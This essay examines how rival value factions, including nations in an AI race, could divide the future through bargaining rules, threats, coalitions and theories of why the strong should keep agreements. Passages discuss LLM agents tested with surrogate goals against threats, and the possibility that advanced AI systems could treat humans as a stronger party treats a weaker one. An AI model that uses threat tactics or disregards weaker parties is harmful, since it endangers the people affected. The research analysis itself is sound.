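Harsanyi and Rawls both kept power out of the choice of terms. A faction that already knows it is strong may refuse terms chosen that way, so bargaining theories usually start from what each side could get without a deal.

### Following power or ignoring it

Suppose the ecologists have an 80% chance of winning the race. If shares follow power, they should get at least 80 points and the welfarists at least 20. If shares ignore power, each faction or each person should have an equal claim, because being likely to win does not make a claim any better.

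Tomasik defends power-based shares on practical grounds, since a faction will reject any deal worth less to it than the race. He admits that this amounts to "might makes right" and conflicts with common ideas of fairness and democracy, but he sees no way around it. Even a faction whose own values count everyone equally can't make a stronger rival accept a deal.

He uses "power" to mean future as well as present strength. He expects the movement to reduce wild-animal suffering to grow, so he would not settle early for small concessions. He compares this to founders deciding whether to sell a young company. Waiting is risky. Groupon turned down $5.75 billion from Google and was worth less than that by 2012.

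Ignoring power completely can also give odd results. In *Gains from trade*, a 2013 post by Stuart Armstrong, a galaxy-spanning republic negotiates with a slug that may own one leaf. Giving both parties equal weight would devote much of the galaxy's production to the slug, even though the republic represents countless individuals. Counting people instead of parties avoids this, but as with Harsanyi's sum, it lets a party gain a larger share by recruiting. Equal votes also differ from equal shares, because a majority can ban something that it hardly cares about but a minority values above everything else.

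The moral objection to power-based shares is more serious. A power-based deal can be better for every party than fighting and still be deeply unjust. Tomasik gives the example of a farmer who still supports slavery. A compromise today would go over 99% against him, he notes, because the farmer's opponents are so much stronger. Three centuries ago, the same rule would have favoured slaveholders almost as heavily and given the people they enslaved next to nothing.

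### The Nash bargaining solution

Each side's odds of winning the race set the minimum it will accept, but they don't determine how to divide the gain from avoiding the race. If the ecologists have an 80% chance of winning, both sides prefer any point on the frontier between (20, 96) and about (44.7, 80) to racing, with the welfarists' score listed first. Self-interest alone doesn't determine which of these points they choose. If the ecologists firmly demand 90, the welfarists can only accept what is left or lose the deal, and the same is true of any other demand in this range.

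Nash (1950), in *The Bargaining Problem*, looked for a rule that two rational people with equal bargaining skill would follow. His solution rests on four conditions:

- No other available deal is better for both sides.
- If the two sides are in identical positions, they gain equally.
- Changing the units or the zero point of either side's utility scale does not change the deal.
- If the two sides would choose a deal from a large set of options, they would still choose it after losing some of the others.

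Only one rule meets all four. It selects the deal with the largest product of the two sides' gains over the disagreement point:

(welfarists' score − their score without a deal) × (ecologists' score − their score without a deal)

To prove this, we can set the disagreement point at (0, 0) and rescale both utilities so that the deal with the largest product becomes (1, 1). No available deal can then have gains that add up to more than 2. If one did, a lottery that gave it a small probability and (1, 1) the rest would have a product above 1, the maximum. All the options therefore fit inside a larger, symmetrical set whose edge is the line where the gains add up to 2. In that set, (1, 1) is the only solution that satisfies efficiency and symmetry. By the fourth condition, removing the extra options doesn't change the solution, so (1, 1) also solves the original problem.

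At even odds, the product is largest when the welfarists score about 60.8 and the ecologists 63.1. When the ecologists have an 80% chance of winning, the scores are about 33.3 and 88.9, so the welfarists get 13.3 points more than they would expect from the race and the ecologists 8.9 more.

Unlike Harsanyi's sum, Nash's rule does not need a common scale. Doubling the value of every welfarist point doubles every product, so the same deal still has the largest product. The disadvantage is that the rule cannot give more weight to a side with more at stake. Nash's "fair bargains" are fair only relative to what each side would have had without a deal.

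Nash's rule doesn't always divide resources in proportion to each side's chance of winning either. In one of Tomasik's examples, a paperclip faction is twice as powerful as a staple faction, so a split by power would give it two-thirds of the steel. But the staple faction knows how to make staples with paperclips inside, which it would not do without a deal. Suppose a ton of these staples is worth half as much to the paperclip faction as a ton of paperclips. Nash's rule then gives each faction half the steel. The staple faction gets 50 points instead of its expected 33, and the paperclip faction gets 75 instead of 67.

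The result also depends on when the parties bargain. In Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise*, MacAskill and Moorhouse note that Nash bargaining might need few resources to satisfy many people today, but not once they are so rich that their remaining wants are linear in resources.

### Other ways to divide the gain

Ehud Kalai and Meir Smorodinsky rejected Nash's fourth condition. Under their rule, each side gets the same fraction of the largest gain it could hope for. Suppose two factions are dividing 100 units of steel. Each values steel in proportion to the amount, and both get nothing if talks fail. Both rules give each faction 50 units. If one faction can physically hold no more than 50, Nash's rule still gives it 50, because the deals this limit rules out are ones nobody would have chosen. The Kalai-Smorodinsky rule gives it about 33 and its rival about 67, which is two-thirds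 of the most each could get.

Two simpler rules are to give both sides equal gains over the disagreement point, known as splitting the surplus, and to have both give up equal amounts from the best deal they could have hoped for, known as equal sacrifice. Both depend on a common scale. On the running frontier, the rules give the welfarists and the ecologists these scores:

| Rule | Even odds | Ecologists 80% likely to win |
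|---|---|---|
| No deal | 50, 50 | 20, 80 |
| Highest total (Harsanyi) | 50, 75 | 50, 75 |
| Maximin | 61.8, 61.8 | 61.8, 61.8 |
| Nash | 60.8, 63.1 | 33.3, 88.9 |
| Kalai-Smorodinsky | 60.8, 63.0 | 33.5, 88.8 |
| Split the surplus | 61.8, 61.8 | 30.6, 90.6 |
| Equal sacrifice | 59.9, 64.2 | 35.9, 87.1 |

At even odds, every rule except Harsanyi's gives nearly the same result, close to the maximin point. When the ecologists are stronger, they would refuse both rules that ignore power, because those rules would give them only 75 and 61.8, and they expect 80 from the race.

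The other four rules still differ by a few points, which can be enough to prevent a deal. If the ecologists insist on splitting the surplus and the welfarists insist on equal sacrifice, they demand 90.6 and 35.9 respectively, and no available compromise provides both. *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (2021) discusses this problem in AI systems that developers have trained separately on different ideas of fairness. Standard rules agree in symmetrical situations, but in lopsided ones they can exclude clearly unreasonable outcomes and still leave several reasonable ones for the parties to fight over. Factions might therefore do well to agree on a rule before they know which one favours them.

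Some rules that take power into account are unsafe to adopt in advance. Armstrong proposed scoring each side from 0 at the disagreement point to 1 at its best possible outcome and maximising the sum. A reader of *Gains from trade* pointed out that if two people value resources linearly and one starts with slightly more, that person ends up with everything. Armstrong replied that someone who does not know whom they will meet can expect to gain from such bargains as often as they lose. But a faction that will bargain only once over the whole future cannot count on later gains to offset a loss. *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* (2023) objects that a bargaining rule should guarantee every participant a gain, and that maximising a sum of utilities is not in itself a reason to choose a rule.

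### Arming before the talks

A rule that rewards power also encourages factions to acquire more of it. In Tullock's contest for a $100 prize, each of two rivals spends $25 to improve its odds of winning. If they instead agree to divide the prize in proportion to their spending, each extra dollar brings the same expected profit as before, so they still spend $25 each and waste half the value of the prize.

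If two rivals could commit to equal shares regardless of what either spent on arms, neither would have a reason to arm. Such a commitment is difficult because a rival that had secretly armed could demand to renegotiate.

*Comparing Bargaining Solutions in the Shadow of Conflict* (Anbarci, Skaperdas and Syropoulos, 2002) studies rules between these extremes. In its model, two parties claim the same land, and each divides its workforce between making guns and producing goods. They then share the land under a known rule, and each does better by accepting its share than by fighting. Making more guns improves a party's position if talks fail but leaves it with less to consume.

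When the two parties are alike, both do best under equal sacrifice, worse under Kalai-Smorodinsky and worst under splitting the surplus. Splitting the surplus gives a party that arms the whole benefit of its stronger threat, while its rival shares the loss from the smaller surplus. Under equal sacrifice, the outcome depends on the best deal each party could have hoped for, and a party's own guns make that deal less valuable. No rule is clearly best for both when the parties are very different and the land matters little to them.

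Anbarci and colleagues left Nash's rule out of their main comparison because it was hard to analyse, though in simulations it behaved much like the Kalai-Smorodinsky rule. A later model, in *Rules for Dividing a Disputed Resource*, adds trade between the parties. In that model, Nash bargaining always leads to some arming, but at least one of the other rules can support peace without any if the parties have a lot to gain from trade.

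These results weaken Tomasik's claim that there is no way around power. A deal has to give each side at least what it expects from fighting, but rules for dividing the rest can differ in how much they reward strength. Even a strong faction can gain from a rule that rewards strength less if it would otherwise have to spend heavily to stay ahead.

### When some factions can break away

With more than two factions, a deal also has to satisfy groups that might leave together. Suppose factions A, B and C want a prize worth 100 that they can divide freely, and any two can defeat the third. If they agree on a third each, A and B could instead exclude C and take 50 each. C could then offer A 60 and keep 40, which would give B a reason to make A or C a better offer.

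The core is the set of divisions that no subgroup can improve on by breaking away. In this example it is empty, because some pair can do better whatever the division. A deal can be more stable if fighting destroys part of the prize. If fighting the third faction would destroy 40% of the prize, a pair that broke away would have only 60 to share, less than the 66.7 it gets under equal division. Equal division is stable here whenever fighting would destroy at least a third of the prize.

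The Shapley value, named after the mathematician Lloyd Shapley, divides the prize according to what each faction contributes. If the factions join an alliance one at a time, each faction's contribution is the value it adds when it joins. A faction's Shapley value is its average contribution over every possible joining order.

Suppose A and B each have 45% of all military strength, C has 10%, and any alliance with a majority is certain to win without losses. The first faction to join an alliance adds nothing, the second creates a winning majority worth 100, and the third adds nothing. Each faction comes second in two of the six possible orders, so each has a Shapley value of 33.3, although A is more than four times as strong as C. If an alliance's chance of winning were instead proportional to its strength, the values would be 45, 45 and 10. What counts as "shares that follow power" therefore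 depends on how an alliance's strength affects its chance of winning.

A Shapley division isn't always stable, as the equal thirds in the first example show. Tomasik notes that it is stable in convex games, where a faction adds at least as much to a large alliance as to a smaller one within it, but he doubts that real situations always have this form. He also cites work by Sergiu Hart that compares three proposals for cases where factions can't transfer value freely. The proposals can give different answers, and Tomasik doesn't know which one the factions would choose.

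### How threats change the bargain

Nash's 1950 theory assumes that neither side can affect the other without its consent. *Two-Person Cooperative Games* (Nash 1953) extends the theory to cases where the parties can make threats. A faction can threaten to do something its rival abhors if they fail to agree. This worsens the disagreement point for the rival and improves the deal the faction can expect.

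Suppose the odds are even and the ecologists commit themselves to filling other planets with suffering wild animals if they win without a deal. The welfarists score this outcome −100 because they consider it as far below ordinary defeat as defeat is below victory. Carrying out the threat would reduce the ecologists' own victory from 100 to 90. The race is now worth 0 to the welfarists and 45 to the ecologists. Nash's rule gives the welfarists about 42.8 and the ecologists 81.7, compared with 60.8 and 63.1 before. The welfarists now get less from the deal than the 50 they expected from the original race.

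The welfarists could make a threat of their own, such as leaving Earth lifeless, which the ecologists also score at −100. If this would lower the welfarists' own score by 10 points as well, the race is worth −5 to each side, and Nash's rule gives them about 57.5 and 66.9. Both sides are roughly back where they started, but each would now lose far more if the talks broke down.

Telling a threat from an honest offer requires a baseline, meaning what would have happened otherwise. *Gains from trade* treats a credible offer as something that improves on the baseline, and a credible threat as something that makes things worse than the baseline. But rivals may disagree about what the baseline is. If the ecologists had always planned to spread wildlife to other planets, promising not to in exchange for resources would be ordinary moral trade. If they invented the plan to get paid, the same promise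 would be extortion, and they would have an incentive to claim they had planned it all along.

### Which moral views are most exposed

In their Forethought essay, Moorhouse and MacAskill argue that threats could undo much of what compromise achieves, even if the parties rarely carry them out. Suppose a future in which people use all resources well is worth 100 points. If 1% of resources goes into carrying out threats, and each unit does 20 times as much harm as a well-used unit does good, the loss is about 20 points, while the original compromise gained the welfarists 10.

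Threats can do harm even if nobody carries them out. People with the correct values may be less willing to threaten others, so they could lose most of their resources to extortion. Moorhouse and MacAskill say they have not studied the subject closely. Little public writing on it exists, partly because researchers worry that spreading ideas about threats could make threats more common.

How much damage executed threats would do depends on the moral view. A view is bounded above if it limits how good the future can be. Some bounded views subtract the bad from the good before applying the limit, so a huge amount of good can outweigh a little bad. Others apply a separate limit to each. Suppose that 1,000 units of good are enough to reach a limit of +100, and 1,000 units of bad are enough to reach a limit of −100. A future with a million units of good and 1,000 of bad is worth 100 if we subtract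 first, but 0 if we limit the good and the bad separately.

The table shows what Moorhouse and MacAskill expect if people devote a small but meaningful fraction of resources to executed threats:

| Type of view | Chance of getting most of the possible value |
|---|---|
| Bounded above, good and bad combined, bad not weighted heavily | Likely |
| Bounded above, good and bad combined, bad weighted heavily | Unlikely |
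| Bounded above, good and bad counted separately | Unlikely, and the total may be zero or negative |
| Unbounded above, bad not weighted heavily | Uncertain |
| Unbounded above, bad weighted heavily | Unlikely |

In the uncertain case, the doubt arises mainly because factions whose value is linear in resources have difficulty trading with each other. If people could prevent destructive threats, linear views would be the only ones for which trade and compromise would probably fail to produce a very good future. Moorhouse and MacAskill therefore think preventing threats is worth considerable sacrifice.

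Factions that care about suffering are especially easy to threaten, because a rival can create suffering that they would consider much worse than losing. Tomasik's paperclip faction can't be threatened this way, because the worst outcome for it is a future without paperclips, which it would already get by losing.

### Refusing, banning and redirecting threats

One defence is a reputation for refusing to give in. *Tradeable Import Certificates for Strategic Supply Security* (2026) models a country that cuts off supplies to force a concession from another. Under Nash's rule, when the parties can transfer value freely, the payment is:

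payment = (defender's loss from the crisis − coercer's loss) / 2

If the defender would lose 10 in the crisis and the coercer would lose 4, the defender concedes 3. In the model, a social norm against yielding lets leaders withstand some shortages without facing political pressure. If the norm reduces the defender's loss to 6, the defender concedes only 1. Factions might similarly concede less by preparing for a breakdown. But the welfarists' loss in the earlier example comes from the suffering itself, so a stronger public will to resist would not reduce it. A policy of never giving in would protect them only if the ecologists believed it and stopped making threats.

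A law against threats would avoid this contest of wills. Moorhouse and MacAskill are not sure that all parties would accept such a law or that it would last, since factions that benefit from threats have a reason to oppose it. The law would also need judges who could tell threats from offers.

Another idea, which Tobias Baumann proposed in 2017, is to redirect threats towards something harmless. *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of Bob, who lets an AI agent make business decisions for him. Alice threatens to spend $100 on advertisements attacking Bob's company unless he leaves the local market. Bob could give his agent a surrogate goal, an extra aim meant to attract threats. The agent would care as much about preventing Alice from burning $100 as about preventing the advertisements. Alice could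 then threaten to burn the money instead, with the same chance of success, and Bob would lose nothing if she carried out the threat.

Oesterheld and colleagues tested whether older language models, such as GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, could follow a surrogate goal in 101 invented scenarios. Simply telling a model about the goal worked badly. Models' responses to surrogate threats were much closer to their responses to ordinary threats when they were trained on examples, or when the task was split into three steps in which the model detected a surrogate threat, rewrote it as an ordinary one and responded to the rewritten version.

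An agent with a surrogate goal shouldn't start protecting banknotes when nobody is making a threat. Without a threat, the three-step method changed the models' behaviour by at most about 1% to 5%, compared with about 9% for the trained models. The method was less reliable with GPT-3.5, which often refused to rewrite the threat and produced usable answers in only 55 of the 101 scenarios.

In these experiments, the agent could only give in or refuse. If it could also fight back, or if the original threat affected a third party, it would be much harder to say what the matching response to a surrogate threat should be. The threatener also has to believe that the agent really cares about the surrogate. Even then, Alice has no reason to prefer burning money to buying advertisements, since both work equally well. Bob could make his agent less willing to give in to threats against his real interests,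 but this could backfire if Alice ignored the surrogate goal.

Surrogate goals are one kind of safe Pareto improvement, a change in how the parties' representatives behave that leaves no party worse off than it would otherwise have been. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2024) considers AI systems that can base their decisions on each other's inner workings. If a bargain fails, such systems could use an agreed procedure to renegotiate the outcome into one that is better for both.

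A surrogate goal protects against the harm done when a threat is carried out, but it doesn't reduce the threatener's bargaining power. If the welfarists' agents cared as much about some harmless substitute as about animal suffering, a failed negotiation would no longer fill planets with suffering animals. But the ecologists could still use the substitute to push the welfarists down to 42.8 points.

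## Whether an agreement binds those who already know they are strong

A faction with an 80% chance of winning knows its own values and strength, so it is not behind a veil of ignorance. It might admit that it would have chosen equal terms if it had known neither, and still ask why that hypothetical choice matters now.

### A contract nobody signed

In *The Original Position* (1973), the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin objected that Rawls's hypothetical contract is "no contract at all". Suppose you own a painting and would have sold it for $100 on Monday because you didn't know what it was worth. On Tuesday you discover that it is valuable. A court could not fairly make you sell it for $100 on Wednesday just because you would have agreed on Monday. A strong faction can argue the same about an equal split, since it would have accepted one while the odds were even but never actually agreed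 to it.

A defender of Rawls might reply that his principles are in everyone's interest. Dworkin distinguishes what is in your interest given what you know at the time from what turns out to be in your interest. Before a horse race, it may be sensible to sell your ticket on an outsider for twice what you paid, but that doesn't make it fair for someone to take the ticket from you at that price when the horse is about to win.

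This objection does not apply to agreements that people actually made. Dworkin thinks a signature is a strong reason to hold someone to a contract, even if they misjudged their own interests when they signed it. The early deals that Moorhouse recommends would therefore morally bind the eventual winner in a way that a thought experiment does not. If the United States and China signed such a deal while the odds were even, a winner that then kept everything would be breaking its word. Without a deal, any duty to share would need a basis other than a promise.

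### Fairness without a contract

Dworkin also describes poker players who discover halfway through a hand that a card is missing. One player wants to abandon the hand, but another refuses because she knows she is about to win. The first player might tell her that she would have agreed to abandon it if asked before the game. In Dworkin's view, this is just a vivid way of pointing out that abandoning the hand is fair, and that only someone with a winning hand would deny it. If she can show that it isn't fair, her imaginary agreement gives her no further reason to give up the pot.

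Rawls mostly agrees about what the device is for. In a passage Dworkin quotes, Rawls says that we do in fact accept the conditions of the original position, or that philosophical reflection could persuade us to. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the original position as Rawls's account of the moral point of view on questions of justice. On this account, the ecologists should ignore their 80% chance of winning because strength is irrelevant to what people deserve, and the veil only makes this easier to see. Dworkin concluded that the argument ultimately rests on a right to equal concern and respect.

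This is a good reason for a faction that already cares about fairness, as many political movements do, but not for one that thinks its cause matters more. Rawls also assumes that the parties can rely on each other to keep to whatever they choose, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Original Position* explains. His theory therefore describes what a just faction would do, but does not explain why a faction that can safely cheat should want to be just.

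### Reciprocity when there is no next round

In Center on Long-Term Risk's *Reasons to Be Nice to Other Value Systems* (2014), Tomasik gives reasons that do not depend on fairness. He imagines two clubs promoting rival text editors, Emacs and Vi, at a university fair. An hour spent helping to organise the fair brings each club 10 sign-ups, while an hour spent on a club's own booth brings that club 15. Each club thinks the other's editor is harmful and counts every rival sign-up as minus a half. The results, with the Emacs club's score first, are:

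| | Vi club helps organise | Vi club works on its booth |
|---|---|---|
| Emacs club helps organise | 10, 10 | −2.5, 20 |
| Emacs club works on its booth | 20, −2.5 | 7.5, 7.5 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma, so if there is only one fair, both clubs will probably work on their own booths and score 7.5 each instead of 10. Suppose instead that there may be more fairs, and that each club helps until the other fails to, then never helps again. Helping is worthwhile if, after each fair, the chance of another is at least 80%. Below that, the extra 10 points from cheating once outweigh the 2.5 points lost at each later fair.

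Tomasik adds that people feel gratitude and loyalty even when they have nothing more to gain, that a reputation for fairness spreads, and that each act of cooperation strengthens a norm that benefits everyone. He advises against cheating even in secret because one slip could ruin a reputation. But he would stop helping groups that do not reciprocate, citing Barack Obama's attempts to compromise with Republicans in Congress, which he thinks repeatedly got nothing in return.

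These reasons are weakest for a faction that is about to win permanently, because there will be no further rounds and it will no longer need a good reputation. Tomasik also thinks you have more reason to help a value system the more powerful it is, so once the ecologists control everything, his advice gives them hardly any reason to help the welfarists.

Reciprocity can still restrain a faction before it wins. Tomasik points to political scientist Robert Axelrod's computer tournaments, in which successful programs never cheated first but retaliated when others cheated. A faction that cheats on its way to power might similarly unite its rivals against it while they can still stop it.

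### Hobbes's Fool

In the chapter *Of Other Laws of Nature* in *Leviathan* (1651), Thomas Hobbes describes a fool who thinks it reasonable to break an agreement whenever this benefits him, especially if the benefit would let him ignore "the power of other men". The fool's example is seizing a kingdom.

Hobbes replies that nobody can survive a state of war without allies. Someone who thinks it reasonable to cheat his allies can join or stay in an alliance only if the other members fail to notice that he thinks this, and he cannot reasonably count on their mistake. If he succeeds anyway, his luck does not make the choice wise. Hobbes argues similarly against seizing power by rebellion. The rebel cannot reasonably expect to succeed, and if he does succeed, he teaches others to overthrow him in the same way.

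Both parts of the reply depend on facts about power, since a faction with a decisive strategic advantage would not need allies or have to fear imitators. Hobbes also limits his argument to cases where the other side has already done its part or someone can enforce the agreement, because he thinks mutual promises without such security do not bind anyone. His argument could therefore apply to a country whose rival has already slowed its AI programme under a deal, but not to two countries that have only exchanged promises.

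Hobbes's case for equal terms is similarly practical. He argues that people who think themselves equal will make peace only on equal terms, so everyone must accept equality even if nature made people unequal. This argument, too, does not apply to a faction whose rivals admit to being weaker.

### Gauthier's constrained maximiser

The philosopher David Gauthier tried to give the Fool a better answer in *Morals by Agreement* (1986). He compared straightforward maximisers, who always do what benefits them most at the time, with constrained maximisers, who keep fair bargains with others disposed to do the same, even when breaking a bargain would benefit them more. According to MacIntosh's summary in *Two Gauthiers?*, Gauthier argues that it is rational to acquire the constrained disposition because it leads to more cooperation, and that once you have it, it is rational to act on it.

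The benefit depends on whether others can see which kind of person you are. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a deal is worth 60 to a faction, a race is worth 50, and signing a deal and then betraying it is worth 90. Rivals refuse to deal with a faction if they detect that it plans to cheat, which happens with probability t. They never mistake an honest faction for a cheat. The would-be cheat can expect:

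50t + 90(1 − t) = 90 − 40t

Honesty is better when this is less than 60, which requires t to be above 75%. If fighting is destructive enough to reduce the value of the race to 35, t only needs to be above about 55%, because a cheat loses more if its rivals turn it away.

Gauthier thought people were "translucent", meaning that others can detect their intentions often enough to make honesty worthwhile. It is unclear whether this is true of governments or AI companies. Rivals may find it easier to inspect an AI system's workings than a president's intentions, but only if the system's owner lets them and they can understand what they find.

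Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who writes the blog Hands and Cities, doubts the second step. He imagines an eccentric who pays you $10 million to press a button that will make you want to tear out some of your hair whenever someone shouts "Eureka!" Pressing the button is rational. But when your roommate solves a puzzle and shouts the word, tearing out your hair seems like a mistake, because you already have the money.

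Gauthier's actual theory is more demanding than this, because it requires people to follow the terms they would have agreed to in an idealised bargain that never took place. Carlsmith points out that people would have agreed to all sorts of things in imaginary situations. For example, you would have pressed the button if someone had offered you the money, but that gives you no reason to tear out your hair now. This is Dworkin's objection again, although Gauthier's bargainers know exactly who they are.

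Gauthier's theory also gives very little protection to the weak, because its bargainers know who they are. In Carlsmith's example, two men, Big and Little, can each give themselves one happy day or give the other man two. If both give, both get two days. But Big can also give himself three happy days by burning Little alive. If Big is an egoist, he has no reason to cooperate with Little, so Gauthier's theory allows the burning. Gauthier forbids people to improve their position before bargaining by making others worse off, but Carlsmith notes that this rule applies only between people who intend to cooperate.

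Slate Star Codex's *Cooperation Un-Veiled* (2014) raises a milder version of the same problem when it considers a morality that weights people's interests by their power. In its example, an employee waits around so that his boss never has to wait for him. If they value their time equally, this arrangement treats the boss's interests as at least seven times as important as the employee's. Such a morality would hold the rich to a very low standard and the poor to a very high one, but it would still require the rich to give to charity if each gift helped the poor a hundred times as much as it cost the giver.

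Gauthier's argument is therefore most useful to a faction that is ahead but still needs its rivals' cooperation, because such a faction has a reason to become reliable and to let others check that it is. Carlsmith warns against assuming that advanced AI systems will be cooperative just because they are intelligent, since they might be to us as Big is to Little.

### Choosing a policy before the outcome is known

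Updateless decision theory gives a different reason to keep promises nobody can enforce. Under this theory, an agent should choose the policy that would have looked best before it learned its situation, then follow it even if the agent now knows that doing so will leave it worse off. In a standard puzzle called Parfit's hitchhiker, a driver finds you stranded in the desert and will take you to town only if he can tell that you will pay him when you get there. Once you are in town, paying him gains you nothing. But people who would refuse to pay never get the lift, so an updateless agent pays.

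A faction that has won is in a similar position. In Moorhouse's logarithmic model, the United States and China start with even odds, and each could adopt a policy of sharing equally if it wins. Before either knows the result, the policies are worth this much to the United States:

| | China would share if it won | China would keep everything |
|---|---|---|
| The US would share if it won | 3.70 | 1.85 |
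| The US would keep everything | 3.85 | 2.00 |

The United States and China both do much better if both plan to share. But whatever China plans, the United States does slightly better by planning to keep everything. Ignoring who has won therefore doesn't settle whether to share, because planning to share only benefits a country if the plan makes its rival more likely to share, or is at least a sign that the rival will.

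The result also depends on how far back the agent goes. Carlsmith observes that real life does not begin with a stated problem and starting probabilities. By the time people make serious decisions, they already know a great deal about themselves. The United States would want the loser to get half if it went back to even odds, but only a fifth if it went back to an 80% chance of winning. Going back far enough to forget which country it is would put it behind Harsanyi's veil, but the theory needs a reason to go back exactly that far.

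### Cooperating with agents who reason alike

Caspar Oesterheld's *Reasons to Be Nice to Other Value Systems* explains how one party's choice could be linked to another's without influencing it. If two people reason alike and face the same choice, they will probably make the same decision, so each can treat their own decision to cooperate as evidence that the other will too. Douglas Hofstadter called this superrationality in 1983.

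How strong the link must be depends on how value grows with resources. In the logarithmic model, a policy of sharing is better than keeping everything if it makes the rival at least about 8 percentage points more likely to share. In the case of the ecologists and welfarists, with a deal worth 60 to each, the increase must be at least about 67 points. If value is linear and the deal is an equal split, even a perfect link only makes sharing as good as keeping everything.

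Oesterheld doubts that most people are similar enough for this reasoning to apply between them. For example, you may already know that other people's decisions to save you from drowning have nothing to do with your views on superrationality, in which case saving a drowning stranger doesn't make it more likely that they would save you. The reasoning is also harder to apply to a faction that has already won, because its rival will never get to make the matching choice.

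He answers that a big enough universe or multiverse probably contains many agents who think about decisions exactly as you do but have different values. Some of them may care about what happens on Earth, and you may care about what happens where they are. If you are considerate towards their values, that is evidence that they are considerate towards yours. The ecologists who have won on Earth would then have a reason to leave something for the welfarists, since welfarists who have won elsewhere might be making the same decision about ecologists.

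This argument fails under causal decision theory, which evaluates a choice only by its effects. Sharing on Earth has no effect in a distant galaxy that no signal can reach, so the ecologists end up with more if they keep everything, whatever the distant agents decide. Someone who accepts the theory can still favour binding themselves early, because a visible commitment causes rivals to treat them better. But a faction has no such reason to honour a commitment that it never made and that nobody expects it to keep.

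Even people who reject causal decision theory need to believe that the universe is very large, that it contains enough similar agents, and that some distant agents care about Earth. They also have to work out what those agents want. These are a lot of assumptions for a treaty to depend on. Carlsmith says it would be strange if the rationality of moral behaviour depended on such things, though he leaves a full discussion for another occasion.

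### Acting as if behind the veil

In *How to Make the Future Better*, his 2025 essay for Forethought, MacAskill discusses people who want to put responsible decision-makers in charge of AI, especially those who conclude that they themselves are the most responsible. He argues that behind a veil of ignorance you would want people to make the pie bigger instead of fighting over the slices, and that "you should in fact often act as if you were behind that veil".

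For the decision-theoretic part of this argument, he refers readers to Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher. In the opening of *Against moral advocacy* (2013), Christiano considers people who try to change society's long-term values, for example by making others care more about animals or God. He doubts they can succeed and thinks success would not be particularly desirable. The veil suggests one reason, similar to Ord's case for cancelling opposed donations. Someone who did not know whether they were an ecologist or a welfarist would tell both sides to stop spending money on winning converts from each other.

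This reasoning is less convincing when advocacy helps people discover better values instead of only moving them between camps. In *Arguments for and against moral advocacy*, Baumann calls spreading beneficial values a promising way to influence the far future. MacAskill's position is compatible with both views, because he recommends building influence in ways that work better for people who are right, such as public argument.

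MacAskill also gives a practical reason. People achieve more when others want them to succeed, and they distrust anyone who seeks power in order to do good, since a selfish person would behave the same way. He adds that people should doubt how well they would use power. But he says these are "not knock-down arguments". Abolitionists and campaigners for women's suffrage and civil rights were right to spend decades building their influence, and well-meaning people can also be too trusting towards bad actors.

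MacAskill's advice is easier to accept for someone deciding how to spend a career than for a faction that has already won. An ambitious person who works to increase the total available to everyone usually gives up only some influence and keeps the goodwill of others. A winner that acts as if it were behind the veil of ignorance has to hand over resources it already controls, and MacAskill's practical reasons no longer apply if it doesn't need anyone's help.

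### A truce or a shared principle

In *Political Liberalism* (1993), Rawls asked what would happen to an agreement when one side became stronger. He distinguished two kinds of stability. One is the stability of a modus vivendi, an agreement like a treaty between hostile states. Each side keeps it because breaking it would be against its interests, and each is ready to pursue its own aims at the other's expense if circumstances change. Rawls's example is religious toleration between Catholics and Protestants in the sixteenth century. Both believed that a ruler should uphold the true religion, so they tolerated each other only while neither could win.

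In an overlapping consensus, each side supports the same principles for its own moral reasons. A Catholic might support freedom of conscience because she thinks God wants faith to be free, while an atheist might support it because he values independent thought. Both keep supporting it when their own side becomes dominant, because their reasons don't depend on their side being weak.

An agreement that rests only on reciprocity is a modus vivendi, so it would probably end if one party gained a decisive strategic advantage. Rawls hoped that a modus vivendi could gradually become an overlapping consensus, which people support on moral grounds. People who first accept toleration reluctantly may come to value the cooperation it makes possible, and later generations may revise their doctrines to support it. Carlsmith describes a similar hope in Gauthier, that people who gain from working together,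 for example in an orchestra, may come to care about each other and not just about what they get from the arrangement.

That process took generations in Europe, whereas an AI race might be over in a few years. It also depends on human psychology, which a faction of paperclip-making machines might not share. Some doctrines could never join such a consensus because they require their followers to rule everyone else.

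While power is balanced, the two kinds of agreement are very hard to tell apart. A faction that sincerely believes in sharing and one that is waiting for its chance both keep their promises, and both have reason to say they believe in sharing. The weaker side therefore has good reason to ask for enforcement that will still work after the balance changes, even from a rival it is inclined to trust. A stronger side that means to keep the agreement gives up little by accepting such enforcement, provided it is safe. Its willingness to accept is better evidence of its intentions than anything it says.

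## Fussy values and futures that blend several ideals

An agreement can be worth little to the factions that sign it, even if everyone is certain to keep it. A faction that gets half the resources may achieve much less than half of what it wants, and a future designed to suit both sides may suit neither. This risk is greater when each side's values favour a narrower range of futures.

### The claim that value is fragile

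Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the dangers of AI, argues in *Value is Fragile* (2009) that unless human values shape the future in detail, it will contain almost nothing of worth. He imagines a mind that shares nearly all our values but never gets bored, so it might find one excellent experience and replay it until the end of time. Another mind might want the feeling of making discoveries and helping friends, without caring whether it had really done either. A third might make real discoveries but have no conscious experience, so nobody would enjoy them. Yudkowsky is unsure whether this last kind of mind is possible.

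Each of these minds lacks only one human value, yet he considers the future it would create worthless. He accepts that people could lose some values without losing everything, but thinks that losing any one of several others would make the future worthless. He also doubts that other minds would acquire the missing values on their own. He thinks human boredom is an accident of evolution, and that most minds that pursue a goal efficiently would explore for a while and then keep repeating the best option they had found.

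Yudkowsky was comparing human values with those a machine might have. In *No Easy Eutopia*, Moorhouse and MacAskill (2025) find a similar danger in disagreements among people. They describe a "common-sense utopia" in which a hundred billion happy people live at any one time, free to do almost anything that harms nobody. Bargaining has replaced war, Earth is a natural paradise, and animals hardly suffer.

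By some standards, even this future would waste most of what was possible. If value grows with the number of flourishing lives, staying in one solar system gives up nearly all of it. If only conscious experience matters, lives full of striving and achievement use resources that could have supported far more bliss. If knowledge and friendship matter too, it would be wasteful to spend those resources on bliss alone. The inhabitants might never notice the loss, because they would all have what they wanted.

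Moorhouse and MacAskill call a moral view fussy if only a narrow range of futures captures most of the achievable value, and easygoing if a wide range does. They score extinction at 0 and the best future people could realistically achieve at 1, and call a future "mostly great" if it scores above 0.5. More precisely, a view is fussy if mostly great futures are very unlikely (for example, less than 1% likely) unless people try harder than they do today to bring about the best outcomes.

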